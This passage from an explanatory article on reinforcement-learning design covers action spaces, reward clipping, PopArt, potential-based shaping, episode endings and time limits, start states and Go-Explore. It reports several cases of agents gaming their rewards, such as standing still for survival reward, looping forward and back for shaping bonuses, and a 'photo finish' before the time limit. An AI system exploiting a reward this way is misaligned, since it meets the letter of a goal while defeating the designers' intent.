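where a is the agent's action and q₀ is a standing posture that the designers supplied. An action of zero therefore means "stand", whereas zero torque would let the robot go limp. The agent acts 50 times a second and the simulator recalculates the torques 200 times a second, so the controller makes corrections between decisions. Holding a posture is not the same as balancing, since a robot can topple over with every joint at its target. But in some simulated walking tasks it is enough. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found that agents easily learned one constant set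 of targets that kept them upright, then stood still and collected the reward for not falling.

The same formula helps with grasping. If the agent sets target angles that would put the fingers slightly inside the object, the object stops them short and the spring term keeps pressing them against it. With the gains above, a finger stopped 0.1 radians from its target would press with a steady torque of 0.3. If the object shifted away a little, the finger would follow it without a new decision by the agent.

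Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, made an early comparison of these choices. They trained two-dimensional simulated animals to copy a given movement, using torques, target speeds, target angles or simulated muscles as actions. These are their scores for four of the seven movements, where 1 is the highest possible reward:

| Movement | Torques | Target speeds | Target angles | Muscles |
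|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged figure running | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Two-legged figure walking | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Dog bounding | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Raptor running | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Target angles were the best or nearly the best choice for every movement, and torques were at a greater disadvantage with the more complex bodies. Peng and van de Panne describe torques as "requiring the least amount of domain knowledge". In their figures for the raptor, the torque version had no controller settings, the target-angle version had 36 gains, and the muscle version had 258 parameters, which a separate search had to optimise.

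Their agents had a movement to copy, which may have favoured target angles. Reda and colleagues compared torques and target angles on walking tasks without one. Target angles often led to faster early learning but sometimes a worse final result. The researchers suggest that a movement to copy already supplies good targets, and that other people had designed these tasks around torques. Eßer, Margolis and colleagues (2024), in *Action Space Design in Reinforcement Learning for Robot Motor Skills*, concluded that much of the practical effect of an action set comes from a better starting policy and from what happens between decisions. A PD controller with a standing posture as its default provides both.

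*Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of action by training agents in simulation to pick up a red block, then testing them on a real robot arm. All four succeeded at least 98% of the time in simulation. On the real arm, the agents that controlled the joints, by speed or by small changes in angle, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Agents that specified small changes in the gripper's position and orientation succeeded in 5 of 12, and those that controlled the gripper's velocity never succeeded. The team also tried torques, but found them harder to train with and unstable in simulation. A script the team wrote by hand also picked up the block every time, but it took about 16 seconds, compared with 2 to 4 seconds for the successful agents.

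Other teams have reached different conclusions about which controller is best. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much worse learning with joint targets than with a controller that calculates torques from the gripper's distance to its goal. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) varied both gains more than a hundredfold across seven tasks and found successful policies at every extreme. But for each pair of gains, an automated search retuned other settings, including how strongly the agent's output moved the target. The gains may matter less than whether someone has tuned the other settings to suit them.

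### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should ask for the list of actions before and after any reduction, including anything a script does on the agent's behalf. For a robot, this means the control formula, the gains, the default posture, the limits and the scale of each action. A label such as "position control" is not enough. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) describes action scales that shared such a label but differed enough to affect the results. The list can also change after training. Azimi and colleagues trained their agents with a gripper that closed when one output fell below zero and otherwise opened, then adjusted these thresholds on the real robot to improve its grasping.

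It also matters who removed each action and why. The same short list of actions can come from a library's default, a rule of the game, or a researcher's decision after watching failed runs. Only the researcher's decision means that someone studied the agent's failures on that task and fixed them by hand.

A second training run with the full set of actions is the most informative evidence. If the agent still learns, the reduction was convenient but not necessary. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the team probably tuned the algorithm for the shorter list, so the auditor should ask whether they retuned it for the longer one. In Pong and Breakout, even the full set of 18 joystick events is a reduced set, because the original games used a dial. CALE also kept the fixed paddle movements, so a researcher who wanted to test an agent with the dial would have to write that control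 first.

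## How the reward is built

The reward determines which of the available actions an agent learns to take. For an Atari game, a person has to find the score and turn it into numbers for the agent. A robot has no score, so a person or, more recently, a language model has to write a formula for the reward.

### Finding the score

The Atari console keeps the score in its memory and has no separate output for it. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) describe a layer of code they wrote to identify the score and whether the game has ended. They define the reward "on a game by game basis", usually as the change in score since the last frame. Anyone who adds a game has to write its reward and termination functions. In a similar package, Stable Retro, an engineer lists the memory address of the score in a file (byte 128 in the example in the Farama Foundation's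 *Game Integration* guide) and specifies the reward function separately.

Building the reward is task-specific work, but it belongs to the model of the task because the makers of each game had already chosen what to award points for. They designed the points for human players, and an agent can exploit the scoring. Machado and colleagues point out that agents in some games can get the highest score by repeating a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a person would consider the goal. Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing in Tennis and Double Dunk beat all their learning agents, because an agent that didn't play never lost a point.

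Most researchers never have to design a reward. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they mostly report results on established benchmarks with ready-made rewards. But in a real application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

### Reward clipping

Games award points on very different scales. A player gains or loses one point at a time in Pong but can get 1,600 for eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man. Mnih and colleagues clipped DQN's training rewards to −1, 0 or 1 to make it easier to use one learning rate for all 49 games. The learning rate controls how far each error moves the network's weights, and larger rewards produce larger errors. A learning rate that suits Pong could therefore make destructive changes in Ms. Pac-Man, while one small enough for Ms. Pac-Man would hardly change the network in Pong.

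Deep networks make the problem worse. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that with ordinary gradient descent, doubling the targets doubles the updates to the last layer but quadruples those to earlier layers. This happens because the error reaches the earlier layers through the last layer's weights, which also grow with the targets. When they trained an improved DQN on 57 Atari games with the real rewards, the typical size of the gradient, which drives each update, varied between games by a factor of more than a million. With clipped rewards, it varied by a factor of almost 10,000.

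Clipping can also reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose one plan earns ten rewards of 10 points and another earns a single reward of 1,000:

| | Ten rewards of 10 | One reward of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the game | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total after clipping | 10 | 1 |

Apart from discounting, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises the number of times it gains points minus the number of times it loses them. It will therefore learn the first plan, even though that plan scores a tenth as much.

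In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600. Van Hasselt and Hessel (2018), in *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*, report that agents trained on clipped rewards ate only pellets and never chased ghosts. An agent trained on the unclipped rewards, with a different method for handling their size, chased ghosts and scored higher.

In Breakout, the reward for a brick depends on its colour, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. DQN was trained on clipped rewards, which made every brick worth 1. Its value estimates of 17 to 23 while it dug the tunnel were therefore discounted counts of bricks, and it learned to dig the tunnel without any information about which bricks were worth more.

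Clipping rewards sometimes improves the score. When van Hasselt and colleagues tested agents on the shooting game Time Pilot, the agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run.

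Van Hasselt and colleagues consider clipping a form of domain knowledge, because it assumes that scoring often is a good substitute for scoring highly. This is reasonable for many Atari games but dangerous elsewhere. If a trading program made nine gains of £1 and one loss of £1,000, it would lose £991, but its clipped rewards would add up to +8.

### PopArt, an adaptive alternative

Some earlier Atari agents divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward they received. This preserves the relative value of pellets and ghosts, but works well only if the first reward is typical. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called PopArt, which keeps adjusting the scale during training. It treats the network's output n as an estimate in normalised units and converts it to real units with the formula σn + μ, where μ is the average of recent targets and σ is their spread. (A target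 is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what will follow.) For each new target Y, PopArt does three things:

1. It updates the running averages of the targets and their squares, μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY and ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY², and calculates the new spread, σ = √(ν − μ²). The constant β controls how quickly the averages change.
2. It adjusts the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer to cancel the effect of the new scale. If μ′ and σ′ are the new values, the layer becomes w′ = wσ/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.
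3. It trains the output towards the normalised target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

The second step keeps predictions the same when the units change. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network's output for some situation is 2, so its actual estimate is 5 × 2 + 10 = 20. The agent then discovers ghosts, and μ rises to 50 and σ to 40. Without the adjustment, the same output would give an estimate of 40 × 2 + 50 = 130, although nothing about that situation has changed. The adjustment changes the output to −0.75, which keeps the estimate at 40 × (−0.75) + 50 = 20.

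Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this step on a simpler problem. They trained networks to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones, mostly below 1,024, but included 65,535 once in every thousand examples. The large number forced ordinary gradient descent to use such a small learning rate that its predictions for the other numbers hardly improved. Normalising without the second step allowed faster learning, but each appearance of 65,535 disrupted the predictions for small numbers. The full method did much better than either.

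PopArt also keeps the normalised target from exceeding √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 when β is 0.0001, however large the real reward. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the size of the rewards in advance, but must still choose β.

Reward scale matters even more when one network learns many games, because the games with the largest scores dominate its training. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learning 57 games from their real rewards reached a median of 101% of human performance with PopArt and close to 0% without it.

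In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained a separate agent for each game and found that clipping rewards still worked better overall than PopArt. They suggest that clipping not only controls the size of updates but also leads agents to pursue frequent rewards, which is a very good rule of thumb in many Atari games. If so, agents trained with clipped rewards owe part of their success to a rule of thumb that people built into the reward.

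### The discount factor and the reported score

Discounting creates another difference between what an agent learns to maximise and the score researchers report. Suppose an agent that makes 15 decisions a second can get either 30 points after one second or 100 points after ten. The larger reward gives a better score. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the 30 points are worth 25.8 and the 100 points only 22.1, so the agent learns to take the 30. With a discount factor of 0.999, they are worth about 29.6 and 86, and it learns to wait. By choosing the discount factor, the designer decides how long the agent will wait for a larger reward.

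DQN trained on clipped, discounted rewards and on episodes that ended at each lost life, but its reported score was the ordinary sum of points, averaged over 30 games of up to five minutes each. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute some of the strange results with unclipped rewards to the short horizon that discounting creates. In Time Pilot, for example, reaching the next level quickly has a high value for an agent that gives little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away.

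Researchers have a practical reason to train agents on discounted rewards even though they judge them on undiscounted scores. Machado and colleagues report that agents generally score better this way, and note that discounting discourages agents from putting off scoring. Hessel and colleagues tried training on the undiscounted sum and got very poor results overall, although the agent beat some of the best agents of the time at Bowling.

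They also tried letting the agent adjust its own discount factor. After each update, their algorithm works out how a slightly different discount factor would have changed the undiscounted reward on new experience, and moves the factor in the better direction. This did slightly better than a hand-tuned value. The effective horizon rose to nearly 1,000 steps or more in games such as Robotank and Bank Heist, but shrank in Surround and Double Dunk. DQN's horizon of 100 decisions was therefore a compromise between games that need different amounts of foresight.

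### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Shaping a reward by adding bonuses for progress can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example without discounting. A bicycle starts at the first of four places in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move between places loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 3 points for every move between places towards the goal. Moving forward now earns 2 points and moving back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

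In a case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A similar problem can arise in robot soccer, where repeated bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring (Brown University course slides, 2024).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ adds

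F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the policies that are best with the bonus are exactly the policies that were best without it.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. In an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum of shaping rewards over an episode, each state between the first and the last adds and subtracts the same amount, so these terms cancel. If the designer gives final states a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on where the episode started, which the agent's actions cannot change, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

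Klassen applies this to the bicycle by giving the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. Each move forward along the row still gets a bonus of 3, but each move back now gets a penalty of 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the engineer's change. Every route from the start to the goal earns 9 extra points, so wandering brings no advantage.

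Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any bonus without this form may make a worse policy look best. Reward clipping doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays best either, as Ms. Pac-Man shows.

A designer can still help the agent through bonuses that satisfy the theorem. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that store their estimates in a table. One receives the bonuses, and the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experience, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts at every step. With almost all the usual ways of choosing actions, they also behave identically. An agent that starts from a blank table but receives these bonuses is therefore equivalent to one that starts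 with a person's opinion of how good each state is.

A potential, the designer's estimate of how good each position is, can contain a lot of information about the task. Klassen describes an experiment in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. The potential of a square was the negative of its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square ten moves away had a potential of −12.5. This is roughly the best total reward an agent can expect from that square, since each move subtracts 1 point. The designer had used both the location of the goal and the reliability of the moves. If every potential exactly equalled the best achievable total, the agent would only need to look one move ahead.

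A designer's mistaken opinion can slow learning without changing which policy is best. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose value estimates are too low may take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time.

### A walking robot's reward, term by term

Robotics researchers have mostly used bonuses without this guarantee. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk at whatever speed and in whatever direction an operator commanded. Their reward is a weighted sum of nine terms:

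| What the term measures | What it teaches the robot |
|---|---|
| Match with the commanded forward and sideways speed | Go where the operator wants, at the right pace |
| Match with the commanded turning speed | Turn as quickly as the operator wants |
| Up-and-down speed of the body (penalty) | Do not bounce |
| Rolling and pitching of the body (penalty) | Keep the body steady |
| Speed and acceleration of the joints (penalty) | Move smoothly |
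| Torque at the joints (penalty) | Do not use more force than necessary |
| Changes in the joints' targets between actions (penalty) | Do not jitter |
| Collisions, such as a knee hitting something (penalty) | Use the feet, and put them down cleanly |
| Time each foot spends in the air (reward) | Take long steps |

The first term equals exp(−e²/0.25) before weighting, where e is the error in speed. If the operator commands 1 metre a second, a robot standing still gets about 0.02, one moving at half the right speed gets 0.37, and one moving at three-quarters of it gets 0.78. The robot therefore receives credit for partial success long before it can walk properly. (Many other walking rewards also pay the robot for every step it stays upright.)

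The reward describes a good walk in considerable detail, although nobody showed this robot an example of walking and its network could start from random weights. Some of that detail has little to do with following commands. For example, the researchers added the term for long steps because they preferred how the resulting walk looked.

People also choose how much weight each reward term gets. If the penalty for torque is too large, the robot may earn the most reward by standing still, and if it is too small, the robot may waste energy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms made learning only slightly faster, but their weights were much easier to tune because changes in scale did less harm. For complex robots, the theorem's main benefit may be to reduce the trial and error needed to find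 a reward that works.

### Specification or partial solution

Researchers disagree about whether a detailed reward like this one describes the task or partly solves it.

On one view, the details of a reward are part of the task itself. A person who wants a robot to cross a room usually also wants it not to damage its knees or the furniture, and a reward for arrival alone would leave this out. Roy lists the many aspects of desired behaviour among the reasons rewards are hard to specify. Some researchers go further and argue that a single number can't express them all. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, contrast this position with the "Reward is Enough" hypothesis, which holds that complex abilities can emerge from maximising one number in a rich environment. The critics would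 give the agent a separate reward for each aspect of the task. This would keep the trade-offs visible, whereas a weighted sum settles them in advance.

The opposing view is that a detailed reward is a teaching aid, which should be judged by the behaviour it produces. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a formal version of this idea, in which the designer has a private measure of success, F, and chooses the agent's reward r to

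maximise the expected value of F(h)

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r. The reward can then differ from what the designer wants, as long as it leads the agent there. This is a search by the designer over rewards, much like the search over environments that Park and colleagues describe. Wiewiora's result supports this view for potential-based bonuses, since they are equivalent to giving the agent estimates in advance.

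Each view fits some terms better than others, so it makes sense to classify the terms one by one. One test is whether the designer would reject a robot that did everything else well but ignored the term. Most buyers would reject a walking robot that kept hitting its knees, so the collision penalty is part of the specification. Most would accept one that took short steps, so the term for long steps either helps the robot learn or is a matter of taste. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding a robot arm for getting closer to an object it has to handle. That term also helps the robot learn and isn't part of the specification, because nobody cares how close the hand was halfway through the movement.

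Readers can check the designer's answer against the published evaluation. If a paper measures success only by whether a robot arm picked up the object, a reward for approaching the object was help, whatever the researchers call it. Rewarding a Minecraft agent for each tool it makes on the way to a diamond is also help if the evaluation counts only the diamond.

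## When episodes end and where they begin

An agent adds up its rewards only until the episode ends, so the rule for ending an episode changes what the agent learns from a given reward. Where the next episode starts affects which rewards the agent can find.

### How an ending acts as a reward

DQN's learning target is r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the second term stands for all future reward. When an episode ends in a *termination*, meaning that no further reward is possible, the program drops this term and uses r alone. The designer chooses which events count as terminations, and therefore when the program treats all future reward as zero.

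Suppose a simulated robot gets +1 at every step whatever it does, and the episode terminates if it falls over. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that never falls collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A robot that falls after 20 steps collects (1 − 0.99²⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 18. The agent will therefore learn to stay upright, even though the reward formula has no term for balance.

For a fall after T steps, the discounted total reward is 100 − 100 × 0.99ᵀ. An agent that received 100 at the start and a penalty of 100 on falling would have the same total. The designer has in effect set a large penalty for falling that won't appear in any list of reward terms.

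Designers often give a reward of −1 per step to encourage speed. If the episode ends when the agent falls, however, the agent learns to fall immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is −100 for staying up forever, about −18 for falling after 20 steps, and −1 for falling on the first step.

In a task that never ends, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy's total shifts by the same amount. If some policies can end the episode sooner than others, the added number can change which is best. A reader therefore needs to know the stopping rule to interpret a reward formula. In tests by Park and colleagues, a simulated hand learned nothing useful when its episodes couldn't end early.

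### Lost lives in Atari games

DQN and many other programs that learn Atari games end the training episode whenever the player loses a life. Breakout doesn't deduct points for a lost life. If the episode continues after an early miss, the player gets another ball and keeps breaking bricks, so the miss does little more than delay scoring. If the episode ends there, the agent loses all the future reward it expected. Had DQN lost the ball just after getting it behind the wall, its estimate of future reward would have dropped from about 23 to zero. By ending episodes this way, the researchers made each life far more valuable to the agent than the game's scoring did.

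Hessel and colleagues call the rule that ends an episode when the agent loses a life "quite specific to Atari", and they ignored the life count in all their experiments. Castro reports that the rule can have a large effect on DQN's scores. It is easy to use without noticing, because some popular software libraries, including CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, turn it on by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium leave it off. Two researchers who train the same algorithm on the same game with default settings may therefore be giving their agents different tasks.

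### Time limits

An episode can also end because time runs out. This is called a *truncation* if the task could have gone on. The standard simulated walking tasks, for example, stop after 1,000 steps even if the robot is still walking.

Code that treats a truncation as a termination distorts the agent's estimates of future reward. If a robot earns +1 a step and is walking well, the target for its estimate at most steps is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. At step 1,000 the code drops the second term, so the target for the same posture is 1. The agent's inputs don't include the time step, so its network gives both cases the same estimate, which settles somewhere between the two targets.

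Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the widely used walking benchmarks by default mistakenly treated reaching the time limit as a true end to the task. The problem could get worse as agents improved, because better agents reached the limit more often. On some tasks the standard agent matched a corrected one at first, then stopped improving.

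The right correction depends on whether the limit belongs to the task. In a timed race it does, so the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny game in which the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. The jump lands it in a trap that costs 1 for every further step. The best plan is to jump on the very last step, which an agent without a clock cannot learn to do. If the limit exists only to give the agent more varied experience, the program should keep counting future reward when time runs out. The target is then

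- r, if the task itself has ended;
- r + γ · V(s′) otherwise, including when time runs out,

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the situation the agent has reached.

These corrections produced very different behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward and staying up. An agent given the time remaining in each 300-step episode learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This gained distance, but the robot would have fallen had the simulation continued. An agent trained to count future reward beyond the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours, even though its training episodes lasted only a few hundred steps, about two seconds each.

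Confusing the two kinds of ending can also mislead researchers about their algorithms. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that learning can suffer badly if an agent stores too much past experience. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result in a simple grid world with a limit of 200 steps. When they corrected how the program treated the time limit, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference, so the problem in that task came mostly from the handling of endings and not from the learning method.

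Reda and colleagues later confirmed that the correction helps, especially for two simulated animals that often reach the time limit. They add that researchers often overlook the treatment of time limits or leave it undocumented. It matters less in Atari, where episodes rarely reach the five-minute limit.

### Agents that learned from the endings

The end-of-episode signal can influence an agent so much that researchers credit the wrong part of the system for what it learns. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, where they trained agents without any game score. They instead rewarded the agents for curiosity, measured as the error in their predictions of what would happen next. Because this error is never negative, an agent that also received the end-of-episode signal would have had a reason to survive as long as possible,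 even if curiosity itself taught it nothing.

Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout, since a player who survives longer breaks more bricks. They therefore removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. When an agent died, the program counted rewards from the next game as part of the agent's future rewards. The curious agents still collected more points than random play in 70% to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how they processed the picture. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play.

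This is good evidence that curiosity can teach an agent to play without a score or an end-of-episode signal. However, the game's restart rule still acted as a mild penalty for dying. Burda and colleagues observed that agents avoided dying because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. The start therefore earned them little curiosity reward.

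*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes another case in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the method it examines, a second network, called a discriminator, gives each of the agent's steps a number D, which is higher if the step looks like the expert's. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive.

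Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output D = 0.5 at every step. This made the reward the same at every step, so it contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a network trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the agent had learned from the expert.

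The same reward hurts performance on tasks the agent should finish quickly. In a small example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert reaches a goal in two moves, with rewards of 0.30 and 0.477, which add up to 0.77 with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that makes the first move, goes back, and then makes both moves gets nothing for going back but earns the first reward twice. Its discounted total is 1.06, so it earns more by delaying than by copying the expert. In a simulation of a robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, an agent with this reward failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations.

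*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects *survival bias*, when positive rewards encourage an agent to keep going, and *termination bias*, when negative rewards encourage it to stop. It proposes a reward that can be positive or negative, but this may not be enough. Kostrikov and colleagues had already studied such a reward and found that it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell a beginner from an expert, so agents often learned to end the episode early. They instead stopped assuming that the reward after an ending is zero and learned its value from the demonstrations. This addresses the hidden assumption directly, but it requires demonstrations.

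### Choosing where episodes start

Atari games are deterministic, so the same joystick movements from the same start always produce the same game. An agent could get a high score by memorising one long sequence of moves. Mnih and colleagues made this harder by having DQN do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game. Machado and colleagues later proposed *sticky actions*, where at every step the emulator may randomly repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

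Robotics engineers vary the starting pose partly to show the agent situations it would rarely reach by itself. The benefit depends on the robot. When Park and colleagues replaced varied starts with a single one, a simulated hand learned nothing useful and a humanoid lost about a quarter of its score, but a four-legged robot did slightly better. The researcher Alex Irpan considers starting states very important. In *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* (2018), he cites work by Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues in which a wider range of starts improved performance on standard simulated-robot tasks more than almost any change of algorithm or network.

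Designers can also arrange the starts in order of difficulty, which is called a *curriculum*. One version begins next to the goal and works backwards. If a reward requires five particular actions in a row, and the agent has 18 to choose from at each step, an untrained agent needs about 1.9 million attempts on average from the normal start. If it starts one action away from the reward, it needs about 18. Once it has learned that action reliably, it can start two actions away and again needs about 18 attempts to find the new action. The five stages take about 90 attempts, plus the practice needed to make each action reliable.

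Someone has to know a route to the reward before they can move an agent's starting point back along it. In 2018 Salimans and Chen took a route from a recording of a person playing Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most agents rarely find any reward. They started the agent near the end of the recording and moved the start earlier each time the agent succeeded often enough. The agent could choose its own actions and learned from the game's rewards, so its network could have started from random weights and never copied a human move. It still depended on a route that a person had found.

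### Go-Explore and the saved games

Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, replaced the human recording with an automatic search. The most important idea in their method is to return to promising places before exploring further. As the full paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), explains, the program has to remember where it has been. It repeats four steps:

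1. It picks a situation from its archive.
2. It returns there by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. It explores from there with random actions.
4. It saves any new situation it reaches, and any better route to an old one.

To decide whether a situation is new, the program shrinks the screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. The search doesn't use a neural network or learn a policy. Afterwards, the team trained a network with Salimans and Chen's backward method on several of the routes the search had found.

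The network scored an average of 35,410 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,347 for the previous best system and 34,900 for human experts. The team also built a version whose archive recorded the player's position, room, level and number of keys. That version averaged 469,209, and some of its networks scored more than two million.

Irpan thought the announcement made too much of these numbers. The highest scores depended on knowledge of this particular game, which Irpan considered a minor problem. A more serious problem was that the tests used only the random wait at the start, while the previous best system was tested with sticky actions. Irpan's main objection was that, during training, the search needed either saved games or a fully deterministic game in which it could replay its route. Most competing systems had no such help, and Irpan compared loading saved games to having a person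 design the starting states.

The team replied in two updates the following month. They tested the existing networks with sticky actions, and then repeated the network's training with sticky actions included:

| Conditions for the network | Average score without game knowledge | Average score with game knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random wait at the start | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Sticky actions in the test only | 19,540 | 72,543 |
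| Sticky actions in training and the test | 33,836 | 281,264 |

These results largely resolve the objection about testing. Without game knowledge, the network lost less than 5% of its score once it had trained with sticky actions, and it still scored about three times as high as the earlier system.

The objection about training still applies, because the search took place in a deterministic game. Lehman and colleagues argued that this is often acceptable, since engineers who have a simulator and only need a reliable final policy may as well use every convenience the simulator offers. They agreed that an agent learning directly in the real world would have to cope with randomness from the start, and that they had not tested Go-Explore under those conditions. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases.

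Irpan doubted that a solution found without randomness can always be made robust afterwards. For example, an archer might choose between a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a large one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny one is the better choice. If wind reduces the chance of a hit to 5% for the tiny bullseye and 80% for the large one, the expected scores are 5 and 40 points. A program that had settled on the tiny bullseye without wind would then be practising the wrong shot. The sticky-action scores suggest that this was not a serious problem in Montezuma's Revenge, but it could be on other tasks.

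Irpan's comparison with human-designed starts is only partly fair. Go-Explore chose which situations to return to, whereas in Salimans and Chen's experiment a person had found them by playing. People gave Go-Explore the ability to load saved games and a rule for deciding which situations count as different. Loading saved games is a general feature of many simulators, and it let the search solve the first level 45 times faster than replaying its routes did. The rule about rooms and keys is much more specific to the task. On Pitfall, another exploration game, the search found no reward using the shrunken picture, but collected more than 60,000 points using the player's position and room number.

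### Learning without resets

Returning to a starting state is easy in a simulator but often laborious in the real world. If a robot knocks a block off the table, someone has to put it back before the next attempt. Park and colleagues list these resets among the reasons training on real robots often requires constant supervision.

Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when nobody resets the environment. In one of their tasks, an agent on a small grid had to collect lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. It received a reward only for a finished salad. Some agents returned to a starting state after each salad or after 200 steps, while others had one continuous life. The researchers also varied whether new ingredients kept appearing in random places during training. They then tested every agent on the same 100 tasks,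 with resets and without the new ingredients:

| Training environment | Success without resets | Success with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes unless the agent acts | 0% | 12% |
| New ingredients keep appearing | 70% | 95% |

Without resets or new ingredients, the agent often got stuck in a corner or in an area with nothing to collect. A reset would have freed it, and new ingredients had a similar effect by bringing rewards closer. Resets helped in both environments, but the changing environment helped much more.

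Co-Reyes and colleagues also tried making the environment more helpful at first, a technique they named *environment shaping*, a term Park and colleagues later broadened. In a hunting task, they added tame deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had caught these, only deer that ran away were left, so the task became harder by itself. Agents trained in environments like this did better in the original tasks than agents given the usual bonuses for partial progress.

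An agent that learns without resets can still depend heavily on its designers. The researchers chose how often ingredients appeared and how tame the deer were, and some choices worked much better than others. For example, when they varied the chance of a random change at each step, 0.5 worked less well than 0.1. They also tuned the comparison with resets, trying five episode lengths between 20 and 500 steps before settling on 200.

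Co-Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these conditions, but argue that real environments may provide them naturally. A litter-collecting robot, for example, would work among people who keep dropping litter. The experiments were all in simulation, so they don't show how often real environments provide these conditions.

Many robotics teams avoid the problem by training in simulation, where resets take almost no effort, and then moving the policy to a real robot. In 2024 Park and colleagues judged that this approach still produced better controllers than training on real robots. Varied starting states remain important enough to appear in the title of a 2026 paper on robot manipulation, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*.

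## Who tunes the system, and what automated design changes

Developers usually train many versions of a system with different observations, rewards, stopping rules and hyperparameters, then publish the version that does the task best. The published agent may have learned only from its own trials, but people used the results of the other runs to decide how it would learn.

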